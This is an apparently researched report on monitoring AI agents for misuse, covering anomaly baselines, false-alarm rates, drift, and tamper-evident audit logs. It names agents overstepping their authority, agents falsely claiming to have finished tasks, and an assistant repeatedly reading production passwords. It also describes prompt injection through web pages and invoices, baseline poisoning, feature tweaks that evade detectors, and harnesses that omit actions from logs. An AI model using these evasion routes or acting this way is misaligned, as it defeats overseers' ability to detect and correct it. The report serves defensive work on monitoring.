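In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) studied systems of three to five cooperating agents, such as a team that plans trips. For each system, they simulated more than 2,000 normal runs and trained a separate baseline. One version of the baseline uses 35 features of each agent's execution, including its duration, token use, tool failures and repeated actions. Another converts the model's written outputs into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A third combines the two.

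All three use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal runs, the network should reconstruct unusual ones less accurately. The score is the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. If two features have values of 0.2 and 0.9 and the network returns 0.3 and 0.5, the score is (0.1² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.085.

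Solomon and colleagues trained the network on normal runs alone, but they chose the alarm threshold that worked best on a validation set in which half the runs contained failures. A company without examples of attacks on its own agents would have to set the threshold some other way, and might not match the published results.

Some test failures, such as made-up facts and biased answers, were not misuse. The table covers only the three kinds of attack: malicious instructions in the user's own prompt, malicious instructions on a web page, and false information planted in a database that the agents consult. LogBERT is an earlier detector that learns only the order of log events. Each cell again gives the share of attacks detected, then the share of normal runs flagged.

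| Detector | User's prompt | Web page | Poisoned database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution features | 82.6% / 40.0% | 97.2% / 8.6% | 80.0% / 75.4% |
| Text features | 86.5% / 23.4% | 91.2% / 9.2% | 71.2% / 28.2% |
| Both | 84.2% / 23.8% | 94.2% / 6.0% | 60.8% / 65.4% |
| LogBERT | 86.8% / 72.4% | 97.0% / 5.2% | 86.4% / 39.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 90.3% / 49.2% | 96.6% / 87.2% | 89.0% / 29.6% |
| GPT-4o agent with web tools as judge | 88.5% / 42.7% | 89.0% / 66.2% | 75.8% / 26.6% |

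The learned detectors did best against the web page, but that attack was conspicuous because it lured the agents into following one deceptive link after another, which changed how long they ran and what they called. An instruction to send one file to an outside address might barely affect those features. Against the poisoned database, the combined detector flagged normal runs slightly more often than attacks. Merging the two kinds of features before the autoencoder instead of afterwards improved this to 81.8 per cent detection with 38.0 per cent false alarms.

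The clearest advantage of Solomon and colleagues' combined detector over the judges is speed. It took 0.057 seconds on average, compared with more than eight seconds for the fastest judge, so a company could use it to check every run. Its advantage in accuracy was less consistent. When they tested another version of the trip planner, built on a different platform, GPT-4o detected every attempt to plant misinformation through the prompt and flagged 10 per cent of normal runs. The combined detector caught 74 per cent of the attempts and flagged 38 per cent of normal runs. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer judges may do better.

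*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways to detect when agents wrongly claim to have finished a task. When each method flagged 10 per cent of runs, a learned detector found 72 per cent of the false claims and the strongest judge found 13 per cent, but half of the learned detector's flags were wrong. False claims of success are not misuse, but the result suggests that training a detector on a specific failure can matter more than a judge's general ability.

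### Metadata or content?

Yagubyan's experiment suggested that the order of tool calls varies less than their arguments, which makes order attractive for a baseline. However, a baseline that relies on order can miss an attack that leaves it unchanged. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared detectors that used only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, with detectors that also used the text of arguments and responses. The main dataset contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The detectors learned from labelled examples of both, so the study shows which features help detect attacks but does not test a baseline built from normal behaviour alone.

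Zavrak's main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random normal session. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The same type of neural network scored 0.640 when given metadata and 0.917 when given content. A simpler method based on decision trees scored 0.975 with content. It detected 92.7 per cent of attacks and flagged 7.1 per cent of normal sessions.

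Most of these attacks altered the text passing to and from the tools but not the choice of tools, which partly explains why metadata did so badly. Solomon and colleagues' execution features detected 97.2 per cent of instances of a noisier attack. All the attacks targeted one model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so detectors using content may have done well partly by learning to recognise that model's writing style.

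Even when it used content, the detector often missed small changes. In one test, it caught 86.9 per cent of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 36.8 per cent of those that altered arguments alone. Replacing one file path or identifier barely changes an embedding. Changing an account number is similar, so checking for an exact match with the supplier's file would work better.

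Monitoring content also creates a security risk, because the monitoring system needs access to whatever the agent reads. The invoice matcher's log, for example, could contain suppliers' bank details, which would give a thief a second place to steal them from.

### New tasks, new tools and real misuse

A detector can score well by memorising its training tasks if the same tasks appear in the test. In Zavrak's experiments, the metadata detector's AUROC was 0.898 when training and testing shared tasks, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new. The detector had apparently learned which tools went with which tasks, which didn't help it with new ones.

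In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors on a different benchmark from the one used in training. Detectors trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, no better than guessing. One of them scored 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to examine the agent's actions, scored 0.930 without training on either benchmark, though most of its alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

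Changing a single agent can cause similar problems. When Solomon and colleagues gave the trip planner a weather tool it had not used in training, false alarms rose from 25 to 89 per cent of normal runs. Rewording one agent's description raised them only to 27 per cent. These results are a reason to train a baseline on the agent it will monitor and to retrain it whenever the agent gets a new tool. Retraining LumiMAS takes just over an hour on an ordinary processor, but the company must first collect enough normal runs with the new tool.

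The experiments are weaker evidence about real misuse. Liu et al. and Solomon et al. generated most of their normal runs and designed the attacks, so they controlled how different the two were. Real attackers can choose actions that resemble the agent's ordinary work. Zavrak warns that attacks in production may have characteristics the benchmarks lack, and cites an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that wrongly flagged 66.7 per cent of normal activity. None of these tests covers a thief who bypasses the agent, as in the Drift case.

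The results support using a learned baseline to detect broken sequences and bursts of unusual activity in an agent with a settled routine. They don't justify expecting 90 per cent detection of real misuse, or using a detector trained on one agent to monitor another without testing it first.

### A commercial detector

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a product that uses fast statistical methods to decide which sessions deserve a closer look. It has three layers:

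1. Lightweight statistical and machine-learning models look for outliers among all sessions.
2. A reasoning system reads the flagged sessions, decides whether each is a threat and explains its decision in plain language.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls, including their parameters and the history of the conversation.

This saves the cost of having a language model read every session, but the later layers can only assess what the first one flags. Misuse that looks statistically ordinary may therefore never reach the language model, which is best able to recognise it. If the first layer catches 80 per cent of attacks and the second recognises 90 per cent of those, the system detects 72 per cent overall.

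An agent has to meet several conditions before Google's service can monitor it:

- It runs on Google's Agent Runtime and uses version 1.2 or later of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python.
- It records logs and traces, including the contents of prompts and responses.
- Its logs and traces are in the same US multi-region storage location.
- The scanning service has permission to read them.
- The agent has already produced some activity.

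Customers must also request access to the product and switch on monitoring for each agent. The list of agents available for monitoring omits any that do not meet the conditions, so it is not a full registry of a company's agents. The invoice matcher would be missing from it if it ran on the company's own servers or kept its logs in Europe.

The service analyses sessions separately from the agent's work, in what Google Cloud calls near real time, so it does not slow the agent, but it also does not block a call before it runs. Zavrak's detector analyses a session only after it ends. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a detector trained on the early steps of runs raised its alarm sooner than the original version. Earlier alarms could matter in a theft as quick as the one at Cloudflare.

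Google Cloud's overview lists the risks the service looks for, including tool misuse, abuse of privileges and agents that abandon their declared role. It does not give detection or false-alarm rates, or say how much history the first layer needs. A customer can estimate the rates by counting alarms during several weeks of normal work and then staging misuse with test data. For the invoice matcher, the test could start with one read of bank details and increase the number of reads until the service raises an alarm.

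## Why do baselines raise false alarms and miss real misuse?

Nearly everything an agent does is legitimate, so even a detector that is seldom wrong can produce mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) applies this point to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. The paper gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. If only one person in 10,000 has the disease, about 99 out of 100 positive results are wrong.

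### How rare misuse lowers precision

Suppose that a company's agents make 500,000 tool calls a day and 10 of them are misuse. A detector catches 95 per cent of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the legitimate calls:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 499,990 × 0.001 ≈ 500
- Precision: 9.5 / (9.5 + 500) ≈ 1.9%

At five minutes per alarm, analysts would need about 42 hours a day to check them all. Catching every case of misuse would raise precision only to 2.0 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to 16 per cent. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 53,000 legitimate calls.

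Axelsson assumed the same rate of misuse, with two intrusions a day among 100,000 events. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 and a detection rate of 70 per cent, precision would be about 58 per cent. He considered anything much lower useless, because studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. He found no such experiments in computer security. He also expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers produce more records but intrusions don't increase to match. This may well happen with agents, which Sharif estimates generate 10 to 1,000 times as many events as human users.

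Published tests can hide the false-alarm problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the test samples. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a detector of failed runs had a precision of at least 97 per cent in a test where 87 per cent of runs failed, but that its precision would be about 6 per cent if only 1 per cent of runs failed.

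Precision also depends on how closely legitimate work resembles an attack. At the same 2 per cent attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues' detector had a precision of 11.7 per cent when all the other sessions were ordinary and 3.9 per cent when they were all "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easily mistaken for attacks. So a company whose agents do varied work should expect worse precision than one whose agents have settled routines, even if attackers target both equally.

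Because nobody knows the true rate of misuse, *Structural Baselines* recommends choosing an alarm threshold by the number of alarms that staff can handle. If the company in the example can check about 50 alarms a day, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent. A stricter threshold also misses more misuse. If the detection rate fell to 60 per cent, there would be about 56 alarms a day, of which six would be true, and four misused calls would go unnoticed.

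Some detectors cannot reach such a low rate at any threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if 1 per cent of legitimate runs receive the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 1 per cent. This can happen when a language model scores runs on a scale with only a few steps. Checking the highest scores first may not help much. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4 to 57.9 per cent of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors were false, and that true and false alarms often had similar scores.

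The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Amazon's cloud security guidance, *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, recommends that software automatically revoke an agent's credentials when an anomaly is severe enough. This could stop a theft within minutes. But if the company in the example revoked credentials at every alarm, it would interrupt legitimate work about 500 times a day. Automatic revocation makes more sense for a few actions that are harmful and clearly outside the agent's purpose, such as an attempt by the invoice-matching agent to change a supplier's account number.

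### Adding a purpose check

A second source of evidence can raise precision considerably. The gain depends on the source's likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which it flags misuse divided by the rate at which it flags legitimate calls. Suppose a purpose check flags 90 per cent of misuse and 1.8 per cent of legitimate calls, a ratio of 50, and analysts examine only the calls that both the baseline and the check flag. About 8.6 of the 9.5 true alarms remain, but only 9 of the 500 false ones, so precision rises from 1.9 to about 49 per cent. Multiplying the odds that an alarm is true, 9.5 to 500, by 50 gives the same result.

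A ratio of 50 is optimistic for a general monitor. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the language-model monitor AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0 per cent of hijacked runs and 17.3 per cent of legitimate ones. That ratio of about 5 would raise precision in the example to only 9 per cent. A narrow rule, such as flagging any read of bank details by the invoice matcher, could have a much higher ratio for the misuse it covers.

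The calculation also assumes that the two checks raise false alarms independently, but both are likely to raise them about new work. If the accounts payable manager asks the invoice matcher to handle credit notes but forgets to update its registry entry, both checks will flag the first credit note, because the agent has never handled one and its declared purpose doesn't cover them. If the purpose check flagged 20 per cent of the baseline's false alarms instead of 1.8 per cent, 100 of them would remain and precision would be only 8 per cent.

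Abbasi and colleagues' results give some reason to expect such overlap. Three of their detectors, which used different combinations of behaviour, tool counts and the order of calls, all flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary sessions. But these detectors shared some features, so the results do not show how much a baseline would overlap with a check against a written purpose. A company can measure that overlap by running the purpose check on a few hundred of the baseline's known false alarms.

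### Unusual is not the same as malicious

Sommer and Paxson made a more basic criticism in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), that anomaly detectors find unusual activity, which isn't necessarily malicious. The "closed world" is the assumption, common in machine learning, that the training examples represent everything the system will later encounter. Real networks keep producing new kinds of harmless activity. A detector may correctly identify the invoice matcher's first credit note as new, but the analyst still doesn't know whether it matters.

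A declared purpose partly answers this criticism. It lets the analyst check whether the agent's job requires an action, which is closer to what they need to know than whether the action is unusual. The owner can also respond to a stated reason for the alert instead of a score.

But an action outside an agent's declared purpose may reflect a mistake or an outdated entry rather than misuse, and a fraudulent payment by a payments agent is within its purpose. Owners also can't list every legitimate task in advance. This matters less for an agent with one narrow job. For a general assistant, a declared purpose broad enough to avoid constant false alarms would rule out very little, so Sommer and Paxson's criticism still largely applies.

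### When normal work changes

A baseline becomes inaccurate when the agent's model, tools or workload changes. The company may not know that the model has changed. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update models and safety policies without changing the address that customers' software connects to. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a possible case. An experiment on agents that adapt to an evaluator's preferences found a strong effect in May 2026 and none in June, although the procedure and the named version of GPT-4o were the same. The researchers consider a silent update the only plausible explanation, but this is a single case and they inferred the update from the results.

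New tools can be just as disruptive. Abbasi and colleagues simulated them by hiding the names of familiar tools from trained detectors. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5 per cent when it recognised every tool to 73.7 per cent when it recognised none, mainly because it had never encountered its "unknown tool" input in training. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept the rate between 5.3 and 7.0 per cent. This is a simple precaution, but the detector still became worse at telling attacks from legitimate sessions.

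Reassigned work can change an agent's behaviour even when its software stays the same. If the invoice matcher takes on the invoices of a newly acquired subsidiary, its calls may double overnight.

One remedy is a rolling window, which drops old activity from the baseline as new activity arrives. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* suggests collecting two to four weeks of activity first. It then recommends weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day's activity as abnormal.

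With a shorter window, false alarms after a legitimate change end sooner, but misuse also starts to look normal sooner. After the invoice matcher takes on the subsidiary's work, the new volume makes up more than half of a seven-day window within four days, but takes over two weeks to do so in a 30-day window. A theft that continues for four nights would likewise make up most of the seven-day window. A company can reduce this risk by leaving activity out of the baseline until someone has resolved any alarms about it, but analysts then have more work and the baseline adapts more slowly.

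Another remedy is to record planned changes. Under Sharif's draft, a sudden shift in behaviour counts as a warning if no signed record of a change to the agent precedes it. In *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, Hirschberg (2026) proposes also checking whether the agent's other patterns have stayed the same and whether its use of computing resources remains within the usual range. Hirschberg gives no error rates for these tests and is a co-founder of ARMO, a security vendor that sells a product based on this approach.

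The record has to explain the particular change in behaviour. In one of Hirschberg's examples, a data analysis agent takes on a new access role two hours after its developers revise its prompt. The revision could explain the timing, but a revised prompt does not normally require new access, so someone should investigate. A detector that ignored every anomaly after a deployment would miss this case.

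Signed records take effort to keep, because staff must log every edited prompt and reassigned task as well as new code. They also miss a provider's silent updates, which leave no record in the customer's system and so look like unauthorised drift. An insider with the authority to deploy changes can also create a valid record for a harmful change.

The strictest response to a model update is to replace the baseline entirely. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, deleting the old baseline, building another in a validation run and reinstating the agent only if it passes. It allows no exemption for the two most important tiers of agents. This prevents comparisons with an outdated model, but the company loses the agent's work during validation. If validation took three days and the provider released a version every month,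 the agent would be out of service for about a tenth of the time. Where the provider allows it, the company could avoid most of that loss by keeping the old version running during validation.

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes a lighter process in which the company tests each update on high-risk tasks before adopting it. This works only if the company knows about the update and can postpone it. To detect unannounced updates, the company could run the same harmless test tasks every day and compare the results. If the results changed at the same time as the agent's live behaviour, a new model would be a more likely explanation than an attack on one agent.

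### Agents that run for only a few hours

Some practitioners doubt that agents on short-lived infrastructure can have a usable baseline. Many companies run agents on Kubernetes, a system that starts programs in disposable units called pods and replaces them as demand changes. Ben Naim (2026), in *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data*, calls behavioural baselines a category error in this setting. If the average pod lasts four hours (an illustrative figure), a detector that needs 24 hours to learn what is normal never finishes learning. A real attack may then receive the same low-confidence label as dozens of harmless alerts from other new pods.

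Ben Naim, who also works for ARMO, replies in the same article that the baseline can belong to the Deployment, the lasting Kubernetes record of which program to run, or to the account that its pods share. A new pod then inherits weeks of history from earlier pods with the same role. Hirschberg agrees that this solves the problem and concludes that companies need not abandon behavioural profiles.

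Ben Naim goes too far in claiming that such detection works from the first action of the first pod in a new Deployment. A new role has no history to inherit, so at first only written rules, known attack patterns or comparisons with similar agents can help. Inherited history can also mislead when a new pod runs a different model or prompt. Companies often test a new version on a few pods while the rest run the old one, which gives one Deployment two kinds of normal behaviour. Keeping a separate profile for each version would fix this, though each profile would start with little history.

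Pooling activity can also hide one hijacked pod among many. If 200 pods share a role and one of them doubles its reads, total reads rise by only 0.5 per cent. The detector should therefore learn a shared profile from all the pods but compare each pod separately with that profile.

### Misuse that a baseline accepts

Behaviour that is harmful from the first day becomes part of the baseline. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* reports an experiment that ran each task four times to measure how often agents exceeded their authority. An agent that did so at least once on a task typically did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of that task's runs. One model was less consistent, but it also completed few tasks. The experiment did not test baselines, but a detector trained on such regular overreach would probably classify it as normal. In a real case of routine harmful behaviour, NordLayer's coding assistant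 read production passwords in session after session.

Sharif acknowledges this limit: "AEBA cannot detect Agent behaviour that is permanently within baseline but intrinsically malicious." The draft recommends checking an agent's components before deployment, for example by verifying the signatures on its add-ons. This helps against a tampered component but not against a badly chosen permission or a dishonest instruction. An owner could also review a list of the agent's learned actions before the baseline takes effect. The accounts payable manager would probably not notice an odd call rate, but should notice if the list shows that the invoice matcher reads bank details.

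Comparing an agent with its peers can expose one that behaves badly from the start. The comparison fails if all the agents have the same faulty prompt or compromised tool. It is also impossible if the agent has no peers, and the invoice matcher may be the only agent of its kind in the company.

Misuse can also consist of small steps that are each within normal limits. Ben Naim describes a support agent that usually reads support tickets and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. After a prompt injection, it reads customers' personal data and posts them to an outside address. A detector that records only "database read" and "outbound post" would flag nothing unusual. Ben Naim proposes examining the whole chain of actions, but in this case it would be enough to record which table the agent read and which address it posted to, because it had never used either before.

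A thief who takes only data that the agent normally reads, in ordinary amounts, is much harder to detect. A nightly limit doesn't help much, because it must leave a margin for busy nights, and a thief who takes a few per cent extra each night can collect thousands of records over a month. Cumulative totals can reveal some of this theft, as can checking that each read belongs to a real task. If the invoice matcher opens a purchase order, there should be an invoice that refers to it. That check won't find a thief who copies the data after a legitimate read, so detection then depends on monitoring where the data goes next.

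Attackers may also learn what a detector responds to. When Abbasi and colleagues changed one feature of the test sessions that an attacker could control, the share of attacks that one of their detectors caught fell from 77.1 to 3.3 per cent. They did not check whether the altered attacks would still have hijacked an agent. Sharif advises companies to keep thresholds secret from agents and vary them randomly. Random thresholds make a detector harder to predict, but two identical actions can then produce different results, which analysts may struggle to explain to an owner.

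### Gradual shifts in the baseline

In baseline poisoning, an attacker deliberately shifts a baseline until misuse looks normal. Axelsson listed this in 2000 as a known weakness of self-learning detectors. Rolling updates keep false alarms down by adapting the baseline to legitimate change, but they also adapt it to an attacker's changes if those are gradual enough.

Sharif's defence is to compare the short-term and long-term baselines. A large gap can also come from legitimate growth in the agent's work, so someone has to find out why the work has changed. But the recommended long-term baseline is a rolling 90-day window, so a shift that takes a year would move both baselines, and the gap between them might never become large enough to notice.

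The company could save a fixed profile that the owner approves when the agent starts work, and replace it only when the owner approves another. As AWS warns, a fixed profile would eventually raise an alarm every day, so the company should not use it for daily alarms. The owner could instead compare it with the agent's current behaviour every few months. If the invoice matcher now reads twice as many purchase orders as it did a year ago, the accounts payable manager can check whether the company also receives twice as many invoices.

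## What must an audit trail contain for investigators to reconstruct an agent's actions?

An alarm shows an analyst that an agent did something unusual, but usually not who caused it or how much harm it did. The audit trail has to supply those answers, so it should record each action and the authority behind it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of steps, so the trail must preserve the whole sequence: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which person it consulted and where the command ran.

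### Investigating a bulk read

Suppose that the accounting system's log shows that a program with the invoice-matching agent's credentials read the bank details of all 2,400 suppliers in one night. An investigator would ask five questions, in this order:

| Question | Fields that answer it | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Identifiers of the agent, the running instance and the host; the certificate it presented | Accounting system's log, compared with the agent's log |
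| On whose authority? | Identifier of the grant; the user and agent named in the token | Authorisation server's log |
| On what instruction? | Text of the request, the requester and the time | The clerks' chat interface or the nightly scheduler |
| What had it read? | Each tool's response, or a reference to a stored copy | A gateway between the agent and its tools |
| What was the result? | Outcome of each call, number of records returned, where the data went next | Accounting system's, email and network logs |

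This order saves investigators work. If the reads came from a computer that has never run the invoice matcher, a thief probably bypassed the agent, so investigators are unlikely to need its instructions from that night.

Because the records come from several systems, they need a shared identifier. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes one that travels with each request. The user's software records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and each service records the request as it arrived. Without the identifier, investigators would have to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several clerks use the agent at once.

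Authority is easy to misread. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Under the firm's policy, each email with an attachment needs a grant from the authorisation server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Three emails lead to different conclusions:

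- *Approved.* The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient at 10:02:15. The agent's log names the same grant, so three separate records agree.
- *Not approved.* The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's complete log contains no grant. This one email disproves the firm's claim, even if the user meant to approve it.
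- *Undecidable.* The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. Nobody can tell whether a grant existed.

Investigators also need a complete log from the authorisation server for that night before they can conclude from the lack of a grant that nobody authorised the bulk read.

### Which cause fits the evidence?

The answers to the five questions help to separate the four causes of misuse:

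| Cause | Recorded instruction | Agent's own log | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | None for these reads | No matching calls | An unfamiliar computer or program in the accounting system's log |
| Hijacked agent | An ordinary matching task | Reads begin after the agent opens a particular invoice | Text in that invoice asking for bank details |
| Insider's instruction | A request for the bank details | Reads follow the request | No business need for the data |
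| Agent oversteps its task | An ordinary matching task | Reads follow an obstacle, such as a supplier's name that does not match | Nothing the agent read asked for bank details |

These patterns can mislead. A lack of matching calls may mean that a thief bypassed the agent, or that someone deleted the entries. Elsewhere in Zhao's case, the mail gateway recorded four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log contained three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Only a further record, such as the identity of the program that sent it, could settle this. Similarly, a clerk's name on a request shows only that someone used the clerk's account.

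Overstepping is the hardest cause to establish, because the investigator has to rule out a hidden instruction in everything the agent read, including web pages that may have changed since. If the log stored only tool names, hijacking and overstepping would look the same.

### An event format that exposes tampering

An intruder or insider may edit the log to hide what happened. The event format in Sharif's draft makes many such edits visible. Besides the details of the action, each event contains:

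- *Agent and host identifiers.* The host is the environment that runs the agent and reports its actions.
- *A sequence number.* This rises with each of the agent's events, so a missing event leaves a gap.
- *The hash of the previous event.* This ties each event to the one before it. The first event has a row of zeros instead.
- *A signature.* The agent or host signs the event with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the contents have not changed since.

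For a supplier lookup, the event would also contain the tool's arguments, which help to distinguish a read of bank details from a read of an address. AIMS, a draft standard for agents' identities from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lists minimum audit fields. Zhao points out that these include the requested action but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A separate proposal submitted to the IETF would create a signed record of the exact request the system authorised and the request the agent then sent, so an investigator could tell whether they differed.

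Sharif's format has event categories for tools, payments and delegation but not for a user's instruction, so a company would have to define its own event for that. The company should log refused calls as well as successful ones. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), an auditor who cannot see the earlier phases of a run cannot tell a clean execution from a retry that bypassed a policy.

Real systems compute each event's hash from all of its fields, using a function called SHA-256. This example uses a simpler hash that a reader can check by hand. It adds the event's number, the number of records involved and seven times the previous hash, then takes the remainder after division by 97.

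| Event | Action | Records | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a purchase order | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Read bank details | 2,400 | 2 | 2 + 2,400 + 14 = 2,416 | 88 |
| 3 | Record a match | 1 | 88 | 3 + 1 + 616 = 620 | 38 |

If an intruder deletes event 2, the event numbers jump from 1 to 3. Event 3 also still lists 88 as the previous event's hash, but the event before it is now event 1, whose hash is 2. The intruder could renumber event 3 and replace the 88 with a 2, but the event's signature would then no longer match its contents.

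Someone who controls the host may also control the signing key. They could then re-sign the altered event, giving it a new hash of 2 + 1 + 14 = 17, and the shortened chain would pass every check. Deleting only the newest events is easier because no later event refers to them.

An outside copy of the latest hash exposes both changes. If the company had stored the 38 somewhere the host could not alter, the shortened chain would not match it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that makes its latest hash available to be saved elsewhere, for example in locked cloud storage. If a company saves the hash every hour, at most an hour of events can be rewritten undetected. The storage should also be outside the control of whoever runs the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's control may provide evidence of tampering, but outsiders still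 have to trust the operator.

### Actions that never reached the log

A hash chain protects only the events recorded in it. If a dishonest host never logs a bulk read, the read gets no sequence number, so the chain has no gap or mismatched hash. A host can also sign a false record, since a signature shows only which key signed the record, not whether it is true.

The log is usually written by the harness, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe as the software that translates a model's outputs into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the log in all of them. In the study's tests, five harnesses ran fourteen tasks, and people and language models then tried to work out from the logs what had happened. Readers could name the fault in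 up to nine runs in ten, but the best reader noticed only half of the researchers' alterations to the logs. A plausible account of an incident is therefore weak evidence that the log is accurate.

The researchers could check the harness's log once they had a second record, kept outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Zhao cites a result from an earlier version of the study, in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the outside record flagged all 28. The sample is small, but one would expect the hash chain to fail. If an agent makes two permitted reads one night, and the same two plus an unlogged forbidden read on another, the logs for both nights are identical, and no test of the log alone can tell the nights apart.

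For the invoice matcher, the accounting system already keeps a second log, and the investigator should check each log against the other. Reads that appear only in the accounting system's log may have been made by a thief, or the agent's log may be missing entries. Reads that appear only in the agent's log may be false entries or requests that never reached the system. If the accounting system recorded 2,400 reads and the agent's log contains 2,100 of them, the agent's log is 87.5 per cent complete for those reads. *Auditable Agents* proposes a similar fraction to measure how well an auditor can recover what an agent did.

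It takes less evidence to prove that an agent did something than to prove that it did nothing else. One confirmed read is enough to disprove a claim that the agent never opens bank details. To assure the other suppliers that their details are safe, the company needs a log that captures every read, whichever route the agent takes to the data. The accounting system's log would cover reads from the live database, but not reads from a backup file that the agent could open directly.

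### When agents create other agents

Suppose Maria, an accounts payable clerk, asks the invoice matcher to recheck 40 invoices. It creates four sub-agents and gives each ten. One sub-agent opens a malicious invoice and starts reading bank details. If the accounting system's log contains only Maria's name, she looks responsible.

A delegation record prevents this by storing who gave authority to whom, for what and with what limits. Here, in the first record, Maria authorises the invoice matcher to work on 40 invoices. In the next, the invoice matcher authorises the sub-agent to work on invoices 21 to 30, with access to supplier names but not bank details. In Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design, each party can add to the chain but cannot remove or reorder the earlier parties. Separate records cover changes of authority, such as an extra approval or a revocation, so an investigator can work out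 what the sub-agent was allowed to do at 2 a.m.

Sharif requires the parent agent to sign the delegation and forbids a sub-agent from having wider authority than its parent. Revoking the parent's key also revokes all its descendants. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise companies to let agents delegate on their own initiative only if the grant has an expiry time and is part of a recorded chain. A hijacked parent can still sign a harmful delegation with its own key, so the investigator has to compare each grant with the original request. Maria's request did not need bank details, even if later records allow access to them.

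Each running instance also needs its own identifier. If all four sub-agents log their actions as "invoice matcher", nobody can tell which one opened the malicious invoice. Shared names would also disrupt a hash chain. Sharif numbers events separately for each agent, so four instances that share a name and number their own events could each produce an event 502. The chain would then split into branches that look like tampering. Adding the host's identifier would not help if all four ran on the same machine.

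The IETF (2026) draft that preceded AIMS requires agents to have unique identifiers for purposes including auditing and delegation, and treats each identifier as stable for the lifetime of the workload identity. If many instances share that identity, a company should also record an instance number, so that investigators can tell the sub-agents apart and still use the shared identity to link them to the registry entry and the baseline. The log should also store each instance's model and prompt versions, because a sub-agent may have shut down before anyone investigates.

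### Why the logs are hard to use

Even an accurate log can be difficult to read. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make agents' logs very large, and that much of the content is repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. Part of the repetition arises because a harness typically sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. If each of ten steps adds 5 kilobytes of text, logging every request in full takes 275 kilobytes (5 + 10 + … + 50), of which only 50 are new. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash would avoid most of this duplication without losing evidence.

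The guidance also warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because of randomness in the model or differences in its context and surroundings. An investigator therefore cannot establish what an agent did on a particular night by running it again. If the invoice matcher reads bank details in three of 20 reruns with a suspicious invoice, and in none without it, the invoice probably can trigger the behaviour. Investigators still need the recorded events to establish whether it did so that night.

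Tools can cause another gap when they run outside the system that monitors the agent. The agent's log may show a call to a currency converter but not that the converter then sent the invoice to an outside server. Records from the network or the tool's supplier may fill the gap, if the company can get them.

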